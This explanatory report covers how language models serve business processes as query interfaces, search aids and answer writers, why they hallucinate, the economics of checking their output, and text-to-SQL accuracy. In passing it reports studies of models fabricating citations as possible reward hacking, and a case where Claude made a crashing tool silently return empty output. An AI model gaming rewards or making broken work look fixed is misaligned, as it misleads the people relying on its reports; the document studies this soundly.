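# Language models in business processes: where they work as interfaces and search aids, and how to check what they produce

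## What a language model does in a business process, and why its errors are hard to see

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Inside a company, the same program can turn a manager's question into a database query, find and summarise relevant documents, or write the answer itself. Each use ends in a few sentences of confident prose, but the basis for those sentences differs, and so does the way to find out whether they are wrong.

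### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. After the words "The best-selling store last week was", a model might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.3 and "Bristol" 0.2. In *Virtual Machinations*, Meijer compares this step to the query engine of a database, except that a database gives a fixed answer to a query while a model draws from a range of likely ones. A more important difference for a business is that the query engine reads stored sales records, while the model computes its probabilities only from the text so far and the billions of numerical weights set during training. Neither contains last week's sales unless someone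 has supplied them.

This kind of training makes text fluent whether or not it is true. Spelling, grammar and the usual structure of a sales report recur so often that a model learns them almost perfectly, while a particular fact may occur once or never. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from enough labelled pictures, but it can't learn the animals' birthdays that way, because nothing in a picture is related to the date. A language model that hasn't learned a date still has to produce a next token, and the date it generates reads the same as the rest of its text.

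People often call this "pattern matching", meaning that a model relates new input to regularities in the text it learned from rather than following explicit rules. Whether the term is a criticism is disputed. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) attributes models' failures to pattern matching in place of flexible reasoning, while Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that people and 46 models make similar errors in everyday reasoning.

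### Why models guess

A hallucination is a statement, source or figure that a model presents as fact but that is false or does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

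Their explanation begins with pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict bulk text. Imagine a sorting task: half the statements in a pile are true ones from the training text, half are random errors, and a program must label each as valid or not. Any language model can do this job if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

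$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

|V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and their real share of the training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. For a birthday |V|/|E| is tiny, since 364 dates are wrong. So a model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones will often write wrong ones, even if its training text contained no falsehoods at all. In a simplified setting the authors get a rule of thumb: the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely miss the capital of France.

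That argument covers only pretraining. Developers then put a model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and should also teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for models not learning to say this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model with a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday scores better on average by naming a date than by declining. If a wrong answer instead lost t/(1−t) points and declining still earned zero, a model with probability p of being right would expect p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

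Figures that OpenAI published for a test of short factual questions show how ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes far more errors. The older o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, adds an experiment in which four models answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Judged on accuracy alone, that is a worse result. When the scoring rule was included in the question, a version of the same method raised the scores of all four models.

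How much the scoring is to blame is less settled than the theory might suggest. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, lists it as one of five hypotheses and calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds support in earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training models to reason worsened their ability to abstain by 24% on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models. In the most direct test so far, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Naboulsi put 900 questions to open models of moderate size at several stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it, and asking for sources made the post-trained models fabricate more. That fits the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that fabrication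 would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The models could also have produced the same numbers simply by following instructions, since the user had asked for citations. Naboulsi's own verdict on whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

The strongest current models still guess. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in business, law, health and other fields, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to get right, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, 8%. Declining to answer at the right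 moment is a separate ability from knowing a lot, so buyers can't judge it from accuracy alone.

### Fixed rules and learned probabilities

Deterministic software, such as a database, calculator or payroll program, follows fixed rules, so the same input gives the same result. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the software security firm Trail of Bits, uses the example of a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. A compiler may reorder those instructions, but it must preserve what the code does. If it doesn't, that is a bug someone can find and fix. The essay also describes a test in which three leading models of late 2025 were asked for a Python version of a C function that adds one to a number. All three wrote the obvious translation, and none mentioned that the two versions behave differently for very large numbers, because Python integers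 grow without limit while in C a sum that is too large has no defined result.

A deterministic query can still be wrong. If it leaves out refunds, it will leave them out every time it runs. But a person can read the rule, correct it once and rely on the correction afterwards, whereas a model's weights contain no such line to edit. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and set to return "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be of little use outside its list. In their later paper, they suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The argument about facts that appear only once in training text does not cover these errors, since book and article titles usually appear many times.

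### Errors that look like correct work

Ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message. A silent error is a wrong output with the same form and confidence as a right one, so nothing warns the user. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this missing warning in nine e-commerce workflows from industry, in which a model calls a series of software tools. Each run was stopped at a chosen point, where the model received the correct value from a tool, an obvious failure, or a wrong but plausible value. Ten models then continued from the same point.

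| What the model received | Tasks completed correctly, range over ten models |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% |
| Visible failure | 51–56% |
| Plausible wrong value | 28–40% |

The models recognised and responded to between 21% and 34% of the wrong values. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did best of the ten, but finished only 40% and 36% of the tasks that contained a silent error. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better. The test was easier in one respect than working with a tool that has a lasting fault, because the models could always get the right value by calling the tool again. Wrong categories did more damage than wrong numbers. For example, "blockchain" is a valid customer label, and it looks odd only to someone who knows that this customer watches local football.

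Language models can also turn a fault elsewhere in a system into a fluent false report, a problem that *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) calls "fail-plausible". In one case, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where a personal assistant expected industry news. The model wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest. Every automated test passed. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent incidents in this system, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. The sample is small, Wu owns the system and classified the failures with an AI assistant's help, and the count excludes errors that nobody noticed.

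A model can also replace an obvious error with one that is harder to notice. Trail of Bits describes a plagiarism-detection tool that crashed on a user's files. The user asked Claude to fix it, and Claude gave a detailed diagnosis and extensively rewrote the code. The tool stopped crashing, but its output was now empty. A reviewer found the new error by running the program and its tests, and traced the original crash to two files whose names differed only in capitalization.

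### One question, three roles

Suppose a sales manager types, "Which store sold the most last week?" From Monday to Sunday, Leeds took £48,200 and Bristol took £47,900, so the right answer is Leeds.

In the first role, the model is an interface. It translates the question into a database query, roughly "add up sales by store between these dates and return the largest", and the database does the adding. If the query uses a column that does not exist, the database returns an error instead of a figure, so the manager can see that something has gone wrong. But suppose the manager asks about last week on a Thursday, meaning the last calendar week, and the model writes a query for the past seven days. Bristol comes out ahead. The figures are correct for those days, so the manager has no reason to doubt them. The query is short, though, and an analyst can read it and run it again. A company can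 also define "week" and "sales" in a semantic layer, a written set of definitions that every query must use.

The model can introduce a second silent error when it puts the database's result into a sentence. Meijer gives the example of a weather tool that returns a temperature of 10,000°F and a model that reports 100°F. The remedy for this error is to give the model a named placeholder instead of the value and have ordinary software insert the number at the end. This keeps the model from changing the £48,200, but it doesn't correct the wrong week.

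As a search aid, the model can find last week's trading report and answer from it, with a link. A broken link is easy to notice, and so is a report that names a different store, if the manager opens it. The error is harder to see when the model uses a real report from the week before that. The link works and the summary matches the document, so only the date at the top of the page shows the mistake.

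In the third role, the model produces the answer itself. The manager pastes in 900 lines of receipts and asks for the total by store, or asks without pasting in any data. Some errors would still stand out, such as a store that closed in the spring or weekly takings of £4.8 million, but a plausible wrong answer like "Bristol, with £48,350" would not. With no query to read or page to open, the manager can find that mistake only by redoing the sum elsewhere. Many chat products now write and run a small program to do sums. A deterministic system then does the arithmetic and the model acts more like an interface, but the finished answer may not show whether this happened.

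All three routes can put the same words on the manager's screen, so anyone deciding how far to trust "Bristol sold most last week" needs to know which route produced it.

### Checking one answer and testing a system

Verification means checking an output against evidence other than the model's statements. The manager who opens the report and reads the date is verifying, and so is the analyst who reruns the query with the right days. Asking the model whether it is sure is not verification. Neither is comparing two of its answers, as in the experiment with GPT-5. That method removed many errors, but both answers come from the same model and can share the same mistake.

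Validation means testing a whole system on cases whose answers are already known, to learn its error rate before and during use. Here the analyst collects 200 past questions about store sales, with answers that finance has confirmed, runs them all through the system and counts the misses. (Software engineers often use the two words in another sense, with verification asking whether a product meets its specification and validation whether it meets the user's need.)

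Validating the system and checking a single answer can't replace each other. If the system gets 194 of the 200 right, the manager can expect about three wrong answers in the next hundred similar questions, but can't tell from the score which three. If the analyst confirms that Leeds did sell most last week, the manager knows that answer is right but learns very little about whether next week's will be. Validation also goes out of date. After a new version of the model, or a change in how the database records returns, the company's error rate describes a system it no longer runs.

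## Choosing which steps to give a model: the cost of an error and the cost of a check

A company deciding which steps of a business process to give a model has to consider how much harm an error would do and how easy it would be to catch, as well as how accurate the model is. If a sales manager wants to know which store to congratulate, a wrong answer leads only to an awkward email, and an analyst can catch the mistake in a minute by reading the query. If the same answer decides which store closes, and there is no query to read, even a model that is right 98% of the time is probably a bad choice.

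### Two costs

Cook's *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* has a chart with the cost of an error on the horizontal axis and the cost of validation on the vertical axis. Cook uses "validation" to mean checking one output, not testing a whole system. Image generation is low on both axes, because a bad picture usually does little harm and is easy to spot. Text-to-speech is also easy to check, but the harm depends on the listener, who may forgive a mistake from a machine but resent it from a voice that had passed for human. Code can fall anywhere on the chart. An experienced programmer can fix a script she could have written herself, but someone who can't program has no easy way to check code for a safety-critical system. The area to avoid is the top right, where both costs are high.

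Here are six ordinary office tasks on the same two axes. Only the first placement is Cook's.

| Task | Cost of an error | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Making a picture for an internal slide | Low | Low: look at it |
| Finding the current travel policy | Low | Low: open the page and read its date |
| Summarising a 60-page market report as background | Low, if nobody acts on it | High: read the report |
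| Copying amounts from supplier invoices | Medium: a wrong payment | Low: compare with the scan |
| Turning a sales question into a database query | Medium | Low for an analyst, high for a manager who can't read queries |
| Looking for unusual liabilities in a supplier contract | High | High: a lawyer reads the contract again |

A task's position on the chart can change with how its output is used. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a framework for testing software that reads financial documents, treats a date as moderately important in a search index but critical when it sets a filing deadline. Likewise, the market report moves to the right once someone uses its summary to set a budget.

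The effort of checking also has to be compared with the effort of doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that using a model to copy fields from documents is worthwhile even if a person checks every output, but that using one for judgement-heavy work is not, because checking the output takes nearly as much effort as making the decision. Professional work can fall in between. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites figures from *GDPval* (2025), a set of real tasks from many occupations, on which an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a finished one. As long as an expert reviews everything, no model can make that work more than about 3.7 times faster.

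The time a check takes is hard to guess in advance. The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh, quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), explains that people usually know when something they are making is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, and so has no obvious point at which to stop.

### The cost of one item

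With a few numbers, the two axes become a calculation. Suppose a company has a model copy amounts from supplier invoices into its accounts, and a clerk compares each entry with the scan. The figures are invented:

- c, the model's cost per invoice, is $0.10
- v, the cost of the clerk's check, is $2
- p, the share of invoices the model gets wrong, is 4%
- d, the share of those errors that the clerk catches, is 70%
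- L, the loss when an error gets through, is $100
- r, the cost of repairing an error that the clerk catches, is $6

The average cost of an invoice with a check is then

$$c + v + p(1-d)L + pdr$$

The company pays c and v for every invoice. The clerk misses an error on a share p(1−d) of invoices, here 1.2%, and the company loses L on each. The clerk catches an error on a share pd, here 2.8%, and the company pays r for each. The average cost per invoice is $0.10 + $2 + $1.20 + $0.17, or $3.47.

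Without a check, the cost is c + pL, or $4.10. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the condition under which a check pays:

$$v < dp(L-r)$$

Catching an error replaces a $100 loss with a $6 repair, saving $94. A check catches an error 2.8% of the time, so it saves an average of 0.028 × $94, or $2.63, more than the $2 the clerk's check costs. If a clerk instead processes each invoice by hand for $6 and gets 1% wrong, the average cost is $7 per invoice, the highest of the three options.

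If the model copies bank account numbers instead, a missed error costs $1,000, and the cost of a check rises to $5.50 because the clerk has to confirm each number with the supplier.

| Loss from a missed error | Cost of a check | Model with check | Model without check | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2.00 | $3.47 | $4.10 | $7.00 |
| $1,000 | $2.00 | $14.27 | $40.10 | $16.00 |
| $1,000 | $5.50 | $17.77 | $40.10 | $16.00 |

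In the last row, checking the model's output is still far better than leaving it unchecked, since a check is worth buying at any price up to $27.83. But the model with checks now costs more than manual work. A company that compared only checked and unchecked output would miss this and keep paying more than it needs to. At a loss of $1,000, the checked model costs less than manual work only if a check costs less than $3.73.

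Manual work is also cheaper than the model with the $2 check once a missed error costs more than about $1,870. The clerk leaves errors in 1.2% of the model's invoices but makes errors in only 1% of her own, and above that loss the difference outweighs the saving on labour. If she caught 80% of the model's errors instead of 70%, 0.8% of invoices would still have errors and the checked model would be cheaper at any loss, so the quality of the check can matter more than the price of the model when errors are expensive.

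The formula assumes that the clerk never changes a right figure to a wrong one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* allows for that with a slightly different rule, under which review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds the error rate that remains after review plus the cost of review divided by the loss. For the $100 invoices that threshold is 1.2% + 2% = 3.2%, so the model's 4% error rate still justifies a check. This rule ignores the cost of repairs. Averages are also unsuitable for losses that the company could not survive. For errors that could cause them, the paper's framework sets a maximum rate for each kind, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it.

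### How a better model can let more errors through

Suppose a new version of the model cuts its error rate on the $100 invoices from 4% to 3%. The check is now worth $1.97, slightly less than it costs, so the company drops it and the average cost falls to $3.10. But errors now get through on 3% of invoices instead of 1.2%, so suppliers see more than twice as many mistakes.

That jump happens because the clerk either checks a draft or doesn't. In Lijo's model, the checker decides how many minutes to spend, and each extra minute is less likely to find an error. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and missing it loses 600, checking is worthwhile only when the language model makes errors in more than 0.85% of drafts. Above that rate, a checker who knows the error rate lets an error through in about 0.85% of all drafts. A better language model shortens the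 checking, but it doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that get through.

This depends on knowing p. Lijo tested what happens when a checker has the wrong value for p, using an AI reviewer that could look up numbers in company filings, with a stated number of minutes charged for each lookup. The draft briefs had an error rate of 30%. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it checked all 40 drafts at least in part, and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Going by the times in the reviewer's instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. One model following written instructions is weak evidence about people,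 but a company that takes p from a vendor's brochure could also check too little.

The person who decides whether to check may also use a different L from the company's. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who weighs her own effort against her own share of the consequences. In the invoice example, if the clerk bears the cost of checking and repairing but only half of the $100 loss, a check is worth $1.23 to her and costs her $2. She rationally skips it, and the company's average cost rises from $3.47 to $4.10. In the paper's model, too, a small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can move her from checking to not checking at all. Workers in the model can skip checks without being lazy or misplacing their trust, though the model assumes that they calculate costs and benefits.

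### When there are not enough checkers

The formula puts no limit on the number of checks a company can buy at $2 each. At three minutes a check, 1,000 invoices a day take 50 hours, which is more work than six clerks can do in a day. A company with three clerks can check fewer than half. Leaving a $100 invoice unchecked costs an extra $0.63 on average, and leaving a $1,000 one unchecked costs an extra $25.83, so the clerks should start with the bank account numbers. The framework for financial documents includes this limit as a maximum share of documents that reviewers can take. If no setting keeps both the review load and the critical errors within their limits, the system does not qualify to run on its own.

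The best measurement of such a bottleneck comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, before and after they adopted AI tools, with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools up to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes), but worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort that follows it, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. The study does not separate review from the other late stages, so checking may explain only part of the gap between 180% and 30%.

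*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) compares buying AI licences without adding reviewers to adding machines at the start of a factory line without expanding inspection. Bhati proposes tracking a "verification tax", the cost of checking and rework divided by the cost of generating the output. In the invoice example, the company spends nearly $22 on checks and repairs for each dollar it spends on the model, so a budget that lists only the model's price misses almost all of the spending. Bhati warns against simply driving the ratio down, since a company can do that by skipping the checks.

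More reviewers may be hard to find. Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation's *The Verification Shift* (2026) points out that a checker must understand the work well enough to challenge it, which usually means an experienced employee whose time is already scarce. A company that gives the job to junior employees gets a lower d, often without knowing it.

### Will checking fall further behind?

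Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this shortage will get worse across the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Their model gives every task two costs. In its simplest form,

$$\text{cost to automate} = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad \text{cost to verify} = \frac{w \cdot t}{S}$$

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, K is the available computing power and stored knowledge, w is an expert's wage, t is the time until people learn whether the result was right, and S is the stock of human experience. Companies automate a task when automation costs less than the wage, and can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget, B. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone".

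If K doubles, the cost to automate each task halves and the cost to verify it stays the same, so more tasks enter that zone. Meanwhile S shrinks, because people learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which companies automate first. Companies deploy the unverified work anyway, since it is cheap and others bear much of the harm. They are reasoning as the clerk did in the invoice example, which is why the paper favours strict liability and compulsory insurance. These would raise a firm's own L, and therefore the amount worth spending on checks.

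The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given and don't model how they would affect one another. They also count the whole wait until the truth is known as part of the cost of checking, reasoning that the checker is liable throughout. This makes strategy or investment decisions extremely expensive to verify, even if reading the proposal takes an hour. In the core model, computing power doesn't affect the cost of verification, which almost guarantees that the gap grows.

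An extension to the model does let AI do the checking, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. The authors add a large penalty because an AI model and its checker may miss the same errors, but they assume the size of this penalty rather than measure it. The disagreement probably depends mainly on that size. If machine checkers miss mostly different errors from the models they check, the gap could close, but if they miss the same ones, the checks will reassure the company without protecting it.

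There is some evidence that the gap will close. In Lijo's experiments, the cheaper of two models wrote 140 briefs with no natural errors. A second model, told nothing about the first, checked every line of 20 of them and found nothing to correct. Writing and checking this way cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model do the job alone, and at the stakes Lijo set, the check was no longer worth its cost. The briefs came from only 20 sets of filings and asked for nine figures each, so the result is weak evidence about harder work. Demirer and colleagues also leave open the possibility that better tools will produce code that needs less review.

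*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a future in which organisations meet the bottleneck with chains of models checking models, and people see only uncertain or high-consequence cases. Such checks can be expensive. When *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) had a model check every step of a coding agent's work, the total cost was two to four times that of running the agent unchecked. In the economic model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), even a cheap, reliable automatic checker that lowers a company's expected costs also weakens the company's reason to keep people who can check by hand, so more errors get through if the checker fails.

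For a single company, the general forecast matters less than the kind of step it is considering. An invoice total is easy to check against a scan, and the price of checking will very likely keep falling. It may take five years to learn whether a five-year supplier strategy was sound, and a faster model does not shorten that wait.

### Deciding what counts as correct in advance

A company can also lower v by changing what it checks and when. Fahn and Li, writing for the University of Hong Kong's Centre for AI, Management and Organization, give the example of software teams that used to review code line by line. That worked when people wrote code at human speed. Now that models write it, Fahn and Li argue, the better teams have people define specifications, constraints and tests before the model starts, and then use software to check the model's code against them.

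This replaces part of the cost per item with a one-time cost. Suppose a company spends $3,000 of staff time writing rules for its invoices, such as that the lines must add up to the total and the supplier's bank details must match the last payment. If the rules cut the cost of the clerk's check from $2 to $0.50 per invoice and catch as many errors, they pay for themselves after 2,000 invoices. The semantic layer in the sales example works similarly, because the company defines "week" once and nobody has to check its meaning in each query. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes the same point about research papers, where an author has to set out an argument clearly only once, but every reader has to reconstruct an unclear one.

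Writing the rules still takes someone who knows the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) shows in a simple model that even with perfect automatic checking, people still have to specify new tasks, because being able to check an answer does not tell them what to ask for. Fahn and Li accept that much office work, including strategy and policy analysis, resists this kind of specification. For that work, they would instead change the incentives by promoting people for catching subtle errors, because most companies now reward the number of documents produced, which a model can supply at almost no cost. They warn that companies that redesign neither the process nor the incentives will drift towards whatever work is easiest to check and remove judgement from people's jobs.

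## Turning plain-language requests into database queries and commands

A model that works as an interface to a database usually writes its queries in SQL, the standard language for selecting, combining and adding up rows in tables. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL. The database's arithmetic is reliable, so the errors to look for are in the query. Most of these errors don't stop the query from running.

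### From a question to a query

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives the minimal example of a question about the number of orders in 2023. A model has to turn "how many" into a count of rows and "in 2023" into a filter on a column called `year`. This is easy because the table of orders happens to have a column with that name.

To turn a question into a database query, a language model first has to match the question's words to tables and columns. Company databases are rarely tidy, so several often fit. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses a mock bank database, built to resemble decades of system changes, in which customers appear under CUSTOMER, PARTY, CLIENT and COUNTERPARTY. If the answer needs data from more than one table, the model also chooses a join, which pairs up rows that share an identifier such as an order number. Then it writes the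 filters, and may have to supply facts that the question leaves out, such as the start and end dates of "last week". The database runs the query and returns rows, and the model or a fixed template puts them into a sentence.

Here is how a valid query can return a wrong total. Suppose the sales manager asks which store sold the most last week, leaving out unpaid orders. The database has one table of orders and one of payments, with these rows for the week:

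| Order | Store | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Leeds | £300 |
| 102 | Leeds | £200 |
| 103 | Bristol | £400 |
| 104 | Leeds | £250 |

| Order | Method | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Card | £300 |
| 102 | Card | £200 |
| 103 | Gift card | £100 |
| 103 | Card | £300 |

Nobody has paid for order 104, so the right answer is Leeds, with £500 against Bristol's £400. The model joins the two tables, which drops order 104 because no payment matches it, and adds up the order amounts by store:

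```sql
SELECT orders.store, SUM(orders.amount) AS sales
FROM orders
JOIN payments ON payments.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE orders.order_date BETWEEN '2026-11-23' AND '2026-11-29'
GROUP BY orders.store
ORDER BY sales DESC;
```

The database returns £800 for Bristol and £500 for Leeds. The Bristol customer paid partly with a gift card, so order 103 matches two payments, appears twice in the joined table and is counted twice in the sum. Every table and column in the query exists and the dates are right, so the database gives no error message. Adding up `payments.paid` instead of `orders.amount` would have given the correct figures.

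In a week when no customer splits a payment, the faulty query still gives the right answer, so a test on that week's data would not reveal the error. Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, looked for such errors by altering the test data. A query with a careless join returned the right answer, 2, on the original database, but returned 3 after Ai added rows that should not have changed the answer.

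Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, sorts the errors in business queries by type, with examples from car dealerships:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Schema | Uses a net revenue column that does not exist |
| Metric | Makes up a formula for customer lifetime value, which the company has never defined |
| Join | Links vehicles directly to the lines of repair orders |
| Grain (what one row stands for) | Counts each line of a repair order as a whole order |
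| Filter | Includes warranty work in revenue from paying customers |
| Security | Shows a regional manager dealers from the whole country |

Only the schema error is certain to produce an error message. Queries with the other errors usually run and return a plausible figure. The Bristol total is a grain error, because after the join each row represents a payment instead of an order.

### How often the queries are right

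The clearest recent measurement comes from *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, April 2026), which tested three frontier models of the time on 100 questions about a sample retail database of 25 tables. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the schema (the list of tables and columns) and once with the schema and an analyst's written explanation of the data. It had one attempt each time and could not test its query first. The scores cover 99 questions because the reference query for one was too heavy for the database to run.

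| Model | Schema only | Schema plus definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The added text is short. The paper gives its size as 4 KB but also reports 8,969 characters, which would be nearly 9 KB. The text defines "sales" without further detail as online sales, for example, and explains that "last quarter" counts back from the end of 2009, when the data stop. Without it, the models often used the wrong sales table, or counted back from the present day and got no rows. The largest errors involved stock levels. The database stores a snapshot of the stock every day, and models frequently added all the snapshots together, producing figures about 1,000 times too high.

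Both authors work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, so the result suits their employer. But they published the questions, queries and verdicts, and they tested a plain text file that any company can write. A Claude model judged the answers, two of the three models tested were also Claude models, and the analyst who wrote the text already knew the dataset. These facts seem unlikely to explain a gain of 17 to 23 points, since the same model judged the answers with and without the text. The differences between models were too small to mean anything on 99 questions. On this evidence, a company would gain very little by picking a better model without writing definitions.

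Even with the definitions, about 31% of the answers were wrong. That is tolerable for an analyst who reads each query, but far too high for a manager who can't read them. Accuracy was also lower on larger databases. Mishra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on invented databases and found that, of the queries that ran, 87.4% returned the right result with 10 tables, 74.9% with about 50 and 68.7% with about 170.

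In June 2026, Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon reported a much higher score in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*. Their system solved 94.15% of tasks (515 of 547) on Spider2-snow, a benchmark whose databases often have more than 1,000 columns. In this system, Gemini 3 Pro looks up business terms in a semantic layer, and a compiler (here, software that turns a structured request into SQL) returns a correct fragment of a query. After up to 20 lookups, the model writes the final query itself, using the table names, columns and joins from those fragments.

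That was the third-highest score on the public leaderboard, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, where the top score had earlier been 90.31%. Scores have risen very fast. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, a system built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the full Spider 2.0 when the benchmark came out in 2024, and the leaderboard for the 547 tasks lists the same model at 23.58%. People still cite these older figures as evidence that text-to-SQL fails on real databases, but the systems tested are long out of date.

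A company shouldn't expect 94% on its own database either. Kim and colleagues, two of whom work for DAQUV, the company behind the system, used a hand-written semantic layer to describe each benchmark database. They warn that such descriptions can drift until they effectively contain the answers to known questions. The benchmark's answers have been public since December 2024. On the 18 tasks native to Snowflake, the database software that runs the whole test, their system got only 10 right.

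Some of the reference answers were wrong, too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 62.8% of the 121 Spider2-snow tasks that have a public reference query. One question is about the weather around a point in the Persian Gulf, but the reference query swaps latitude and longitude and searches north-western Ukraine. XLANG Lab updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and colleagues audited, so the June score may depend less on such mistakes. On another benchmark, BIRD, correcting a sample of 100 questions moved some systems up or down by as many as nine places out of 16, which is a good reason not to choose a product by its rank.

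### Refusals and confident wrong numbers

In the Cube test, models didn't have to follow the definitions. A model could read that "sales" means online sales and still query another table. Many commercial semantic layers instead let the model choose only a metric, such as revenue, and how to group it, such as by region. A compiler then writes the SQL by fixed rules, or returns an error if the request doesn't fit the definitions.

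*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compared querying through a semantic layer with letting the model write the SQL. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. They used 11 questions about a fictional insurer and ran each one 20 times. Three of the 11 needed joins that the layer could not express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*.

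| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex writes SQL | Either model with the semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that the layer covers | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% |
| 3 that it does not cover | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% |

The totals differ by only eight points, but the failures have very different consequences. Ganz and Perigaud report that when direct SQL failed, the user typically got a plausible wrong number. The semantic layer's 0% consists of error messages, so the user knew there was no answer and could ask an analyst. After dbt Labs added three tables that joined existing ones in advance, the semantic layer's score rose to 98.2% with Claude and 100% with GPT, while direct SQL on the same improved data reached 90.0% and 84.1%.

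The claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data is too strong. The compiler guarantees the joins and the formula, but the model still chooses the metric. If the manager means sales after refunds and the model picks sales before refunds, she gets a wrong number with no warning.

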